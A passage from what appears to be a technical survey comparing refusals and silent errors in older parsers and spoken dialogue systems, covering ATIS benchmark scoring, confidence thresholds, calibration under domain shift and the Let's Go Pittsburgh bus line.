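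A rough calculation suggests how much annotation the same effort might produce. At MacKinlay and colleagues' cautious rate of 40 sentences an hour, one person working 1,600 hours a year would annotate 64,000 sentences in a year, nine times as many as the Dutch parsers learned from. Those sentences could come from twenty domains instead of one. But annotators reach that rate by choosing among analyses that a grammar proposes, so someone must already have written the grammar. Ivanova and colleagues' learned parsers also depended on a grammar, the ERG, which had supplied the candidate trees for their training text.

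The two approaches also require work at different times. A hand-written grammar takes years of work before it is useful, but most of its rules then apply to any domain. Adapting it may take only some new dictionary entries and a few days of annotation for the ranking model. A learned parser is ready as soon as a treebank exists, but each distant domain may require another sample of labelled text. None of these studies gave the two approaches equal amounts of labour.

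## Refusals and silent errors in systems put to use

When a parser in Ivanova and colleagues' tests returned no analysis of a sentence, the scoring program filled in dummy links, so a refusal scored the same as an analysis with every link wrong. The difference matters to users, who can see a refusal and rephrase the sentence but may never notice a wrong analysis.

Learned parsers almost always return an analysis. In a test on 1,414 Wall Street Journal sentences, Bohnet and Nivre's parser analysed every sentence and the Berkeley parser analysed all but one. The ERG parser uses a hand-written grammar. A faster version of it, which rules out unlikely word categories in advance, failed on 13 of the sentences, even though the test included only sentences that the grammar could analyse. Hand-written grammars failed far more often on text that had not been selected in this way.

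### Words missing from a recognizer's list

A speech recognizer can only output words in its vocabulary. Bazzi (2002), in *Modelling Out-of-Vocabulary Words for Robust Speech Recognition*, explains that the recognizer replaces any other word with a known one that sounds similar, and that the error tends to spread to neighbouring words. If the vocabulary lacks "trout", "they stocked trout" might become "they stock drought". The language model then predicts the next two words partly from "drought". Every word in the transcript is ordinary English, so nothing shows the reader where the unknown word was.

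Hetherington (1995), in *New words*, measured about 1.5 word errors for each new word. At that rate, the unknown words Rosenfeld found, 3.9 percent of the words in Associated Press stories and 2.2 percent in new Journal articles, would add about 6 and 3 points to the word error rate, respectively. A longer word list helps, but Hetherington found that new words turn up however long the list is. MIT OpenCourseWare's *OOV Modelling* mentions two other remedies. A recognizer can include a general model of an unknown word, which it chooses when no known word fits, or it can use confidence scores to flag doubtful words.

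### Rule systems that answer from fragments

In the early 1990s, the designers of hand-written systems stopped requiring a complete analysis of every sentence. Seneff (1992), in *A Relaxation Method for Understanding Spontaneous Speech Utterances*, reports that more than a third of the sentences in one set of air travel questions fell outside the grammar of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) system. For these sentences, a new version of the parser took the longest phrase it could analyse, moved on to the next, and combined their meanings. From "How long does flight two eighty one remain in Denver", it recovered "how long", "flight two eighty one" and "in Denver", which was enough to look up the connection time.

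Stallard and Bobrow (1992), in *Fragment Processing in the DELPHI System*, measured the effect of a similar method at the research company BBN. With the strict grammar alone, the system answered 69.3 percent of questions correctly and 7.4 percent wrongly, and refused 23.3 percent. When it could also use fragments to fill in a standard form (origin, destination, time and so on), the figures were 78.3, 9.6 and 12.1 percent. About four fifths of the refusals that disappeared became correct answers. The system degraded gracefully, doing somewhat worse on input its designers had not foreseen instead of failing outright.

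Hand-written rules also produced silent errors. When a speaker stuttered over "a flight", MIT's system took "A a" as "AA", the code for American Airlines. In *Experiments in Evaluating Interactive Spoken Language Systems*, Polifroni, Hirschman and colleagues describe a request for a flight "by six seat airplane", which the system interpreted as a flight before six in the morning. It replied that there were no flights leaving before 6:00 a.m., so an attentive user could have spotted the mistake. But the automatic scoring program counted the answer as correct because no flight matched the real request either.

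### The price of a wrong answer

These systems took part in official tests on questions from the Air Travel Information System (ATIS) collection, which had to set a price on wrong answers. Pallett, Dahlgren and colleagues (1992), in *DARPA February 1992 ATIS Benchmark Test Results*, define the measure:

weighted error = 2 × percentage answered wrongly + percentage refused

A system that refuses every question scores 100. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected penalty is 2 × (1 − p) for giving it and 1 for refusing, so answering lowers the expected score whenever p is above one half. *Benchmark Tests for the DARPA Spoken Language Program* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1993) reports that scores on typed transcripts in the next round ranged from 12.3 to 101.5, so the worst system would have done slightly better by refusing every question.

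Appelt and Jackson (1992), in *SRI International Results February 1992 ATIS Benchmark Test*, show how a designer could trade one kind of failure for the other. Their system matched each question to templates and calculated the share of its words that the best template accounted for. If the share was below a threshold, it refused to answer. These are the results for 687 questions, using transcripts instead of speech:

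| Setting | Right | Wrong | Refused | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest (0.99) | 480 | 38 | 169 | 35.7 |
| Official (0.85) | 533 | 60 | 94 | 31.1 |
| Loosest (0.01) | 565 | 98 | 24 | 32.0 |

Moving from the strictest setting to the official one added 53 right answers and 22 wrong ones, which easily passes the one-half rule. The loosest setting added another 32 right and 38 wrong, which doesn't pass, though it also changed how the system used earlier questions. When SRI collected data from live users, it chose a threshold of about 0.5, reasoning that even an imperfect answer keeps a conversation going better than repeated refusals.

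The penalty influenced other groups' systems. Seneff's system refused any question containing "between" if it had not understood that word. In *The Semantic Linker* (1993), Stallard and Bobrow describe how a new method of combining fragments cut BBN's weighted error from 32 to 22 percent. For the official test, they made the system discard last-resort guesses that left out obviously important phrases.

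Seneff thought the penalty for wrong answers was too high. If a system mistakes "Tuesday" for "Thursday" in a long request, the user can add "On Tuesday", but after a refusal the user has to repeat the whole request. Seneff examined 62 spoken questions that the system had answered wrongly only because of recognition errors. The system still identified 163 of the 213 details in them, such as cities and times, though it also added 21 that were not in the questions.

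The scoring also left out the questions where a refusal would have been most appropriate. In the February 1992 test, 284 of the 971 questions had no proper answer, most often because they asked for something outside the database. NIST did not score the replies to these, so giving a nonsensical answer instead of refusing did not lower a system's score.

### Users with a strict and a robust parser

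Polifroni and colleagues tested Seneff's argument on people. Fifteen MIT students and staff each tried to solve four travel problems, two with the strict parser and two with the robust one, which could answer from fragments. A typist entered their questions, so recognition errors played no part. The counts of problems follow from the percentages that Polifroni and colleagues report:

| | Strict parser | Robust parser |
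|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 48% | 75% |
| Questions answered wrongly | 1% | 18% |
| Questions refused | 51% | 6% |
| Problems solved | 21 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Problems with a wrong solution | 4 | 3 |
| Problems abandoned | 5 | 0 |

The robust parser gave many more wrong answers, but its users did not reach more wrong solutions. They could see the flights on the screen and ask again. Refusals did more damage than wrong answers. Users abandoned five problems, all after long runs of refusals.

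Wrong answers still slowed users down. In the hardest problem, the robust parser interpreted "about two" in "about two hundred dollars" as a time of day, which badly misdirected several conversations. Users took about 12 percent longer on that problem with the robust parser than with the strict one, though more of them solved it. Thirty attempts with each parser are too few for precise figures. The result also applies only where users can check an answer and try again, which someone running a parser over a million sentences cannot do.

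### Confidence scores

A learned system can also refuse if it has a way to estimate that its output is probably wrong. For a speech recognizer, the usual estimate is the posterior probability, the probability of the words W given the sound A. A recognizer can ignore P(A) when it picks the best sentence, but for a confidence score it has to divide by P(A). It approximates P(A) by adding up P(A | V) × P(V) for all the sentences V still in competition:

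P(W | A) = P(A | W) × P(W) / Σ P(A | V) × P(V)

The confidence in a word is the sum of the probabilities of all the candidate sentences that contain it in that position. Suppose the candidates are "flights to Boston" (0.5), "flight to Boston" (0.2) and "flights to Austin" (0.3). Then "Boston" has a confidence of 0.7 and "to" has 1.0. With a rejection threshold of 0.8, the system would ask the caller to repeat the city.

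The sum covers only sentences the recognizer can produce. If the caller says "Augusta" and the word list lacks it, "Austin" may be the only similar city on it. The posterior for "Austin" could then be close to 1, even though it matches the sound poorly.

Confidence scores are calibrated if they match accuracy, so that 70 percent of the words with a confidence of 0.7 are correct. To check this, a developer groups the words by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The calibration error is the average gap between the two, weighted by group size.

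Statistical models of the period could be badly calibrated even on familiar material. Rosenfeld notes that document classifiers typically gave one class a posterior of virtually one, which could not be right because their average error rate was well above zero. They were overconfident because they treated each word in a document as independent evidence. Suppose "trout" is three times as likely in a text about fishing as in one about cooking. If it occurs ten times, the classifier multiplies the odds in favor of fishing by 3 ten times, or by 59,049. But a writer who has mentioned trout once will probably do so again in either kind of text, so the repeats add little evidence. Speech recognizers that multiply probabilities over 100 similar frames a second have the same problem.

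### A threshold applied to different speech

Domain shift can spoil a threshold that worked well before. In this invented example, a developer calibrates a recognizer on laboratory speech and then puts it on a public telephone line. Each column covers 1,000 words:

| Confidence | Laboratory words | Correct | Telephone words | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 800 | 760 (95%) | 400 | 300 (75%) |
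| 0.70 | 100 | 70 (70%) | 250 | 125 (50%) |
| 0.30 | 100 | 30 (30%) | 350 | 70 (20%) |

With a threshold of 0.8, the system accepts 800 laboratory words, of which 5 percent are wrong. On the telephone it accepts only 400. The drop is a sign of trouble, but 25 percent of the accepted words are still wrong. The calibration error rises from zero to 16.5 points (0.4 × 20 + 0.25 × 20 + 0.35 × 10). Raising the threshold cannot restore the old 5 percent, because even the highest-scoring group is only 75 percent correct. The developer can't discover these error rates without transcribing some telephone speech.

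Appelt and Jackson's results contain a real case of much the same thing. Their threshold used the share of words matched instead of a posterior, and they applied the same settings to clean transcripts and to the output of a recognizer. These percentages follow from their counts:

| Setting | Wrong among answers, transcripts | Wrong among answers, speech | Refused, transcripts | Refused, speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
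| Strictest | 7.3% | 12.8% | 24.6% | 29.4% |
| Official | 10.1% | 13.5% | 13.7% | 25.3% |
| Loosest | 14.8% | 16.8% | 3.5% | 19.5% |

At the official threshold setting, the system refused most of the questions spoiled by recognition errors, as intended. Compared with the loosest setting, the strictest halved the share of wrong answers on transcripts but only lowered it from 16.8 to 12.8 percent on speech. One likely reason is that a question with the wrong city in it can still match a template perfectly.

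Seneff made the refusal rules stricter for speech. On transcripts, MIT's system answered 13 percent of questions wrongly and refused 7 percent. With MIT's own recognizer and the stricter rules, it answered 14 percent wrongly and refused 25 percent. With a more accurate recognizer from SRI but the rules for transcripts, it answered 19 percent wrongly and refused 12 percent. The stricter rules evidently kept wrong answers down but caused many more refusals.

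### A bus information line in Pittsburgh

People who volunteer for an experiment differ from people who call because they need bus information. In March 2005, Carnegie Mellon University opened its experimental telephone system, Let's Go, to the Pittsburgh public at night and in the early morning, when the transit authority's operators were off duty. Eskenazi, Black and colleagues report in *Let's Go Lab* that the system went on to answer more than 52,000 calls.

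For *Let's Go Public! Taking a Spoken Dialog System to the Real World* (2005), Raux, Langner and colleagues transcribed every call from the first three weeks of public use. The word error rate was 68 percent, or 60 percent excluding background noise and remarks to other people. In more controlled conditions, the same recognizer and acoustic models had word error rates of 17 percent for native speakers and 43 percent for non-native speakers. Members of the public called from the street and from rooms with loud televisions or crying babies. Some asked for routes the system did not cover, although a recording had just listed the ones it did.

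The designers had expected trouble, so they made the system ask for the departure stop, destination and time one by one and confirm each answer. This let callers hear most errors that would otherwise have been silent, but callers could get stuck if the system kept failing to recognize a stop. About 43 percent of calls succeeded.

In *Doing Research on a Deployed Spoken Dialogue System*, Raux, Bohus and colleagues (2006) counted a call as complete if the system had collected enough information to give a result or to explain that it didn't cover the request. When people listened to a sample of the complete calls, they judged only 79 percent successful, so an operator who relied on the system's logs would have missed the failures among the rest.

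Refusals also caused problems. After the system failed to understand a caller, it understood the next utterance correctly only 19.8 percent of the time. Callers tended to interrupt as soon as they heard "Sorry, I didn't catch that," so they missed the advice that followed. The designers removed the apology, shortened the prompts and asked callers to do specific things, such as speak louder or use fewer words. The recovery rate then rose to 24.1 percent.

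It is much harder to tell from such calls why recognition was so poor. The noise, telephones, callers, wording and language model had all changed at once. The designers had trained the language model on artificial sentences because they had no suitable calls yet. Raux, Bohus and colleagues retrained the acoustic models on the transcribed calls, but recognition improved only marginally. They suspected the models were too simple for the task. Calls with more word errors clearly succeeded less often, but noise or an impatient caller could have contributed to both the errors and the failures.

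Some calls failed for reasons unrelated to vocabulary or accent. In 102 calls that the researchers examined closely, 85 percent had at least one turn-taking error, such as the system mistaking a noise for an interruption or a pause for the end of a sentence. These errors were the main reason that about a tenth of the calls broke down, or roughly a fifth of all failed calls. A test on recorded sentences with their beginnings and ends already marked would not have revealed these errors.

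For two months the researchers tested three opening questions on the public line, with about 1,000 calls each. After "What can I do for you?", callers spoke for 2.8 seconds on average, and the system understood nothing in 53 percent of their first replies. When it asked for a bus number or departure place, callers spoke for 1.7 seconds on average, and it understood nothing in 32 percent of first replies. The share of completed calls was similar (51.5 and 54.9 percent) because the system switched to the narrower question after two failures.
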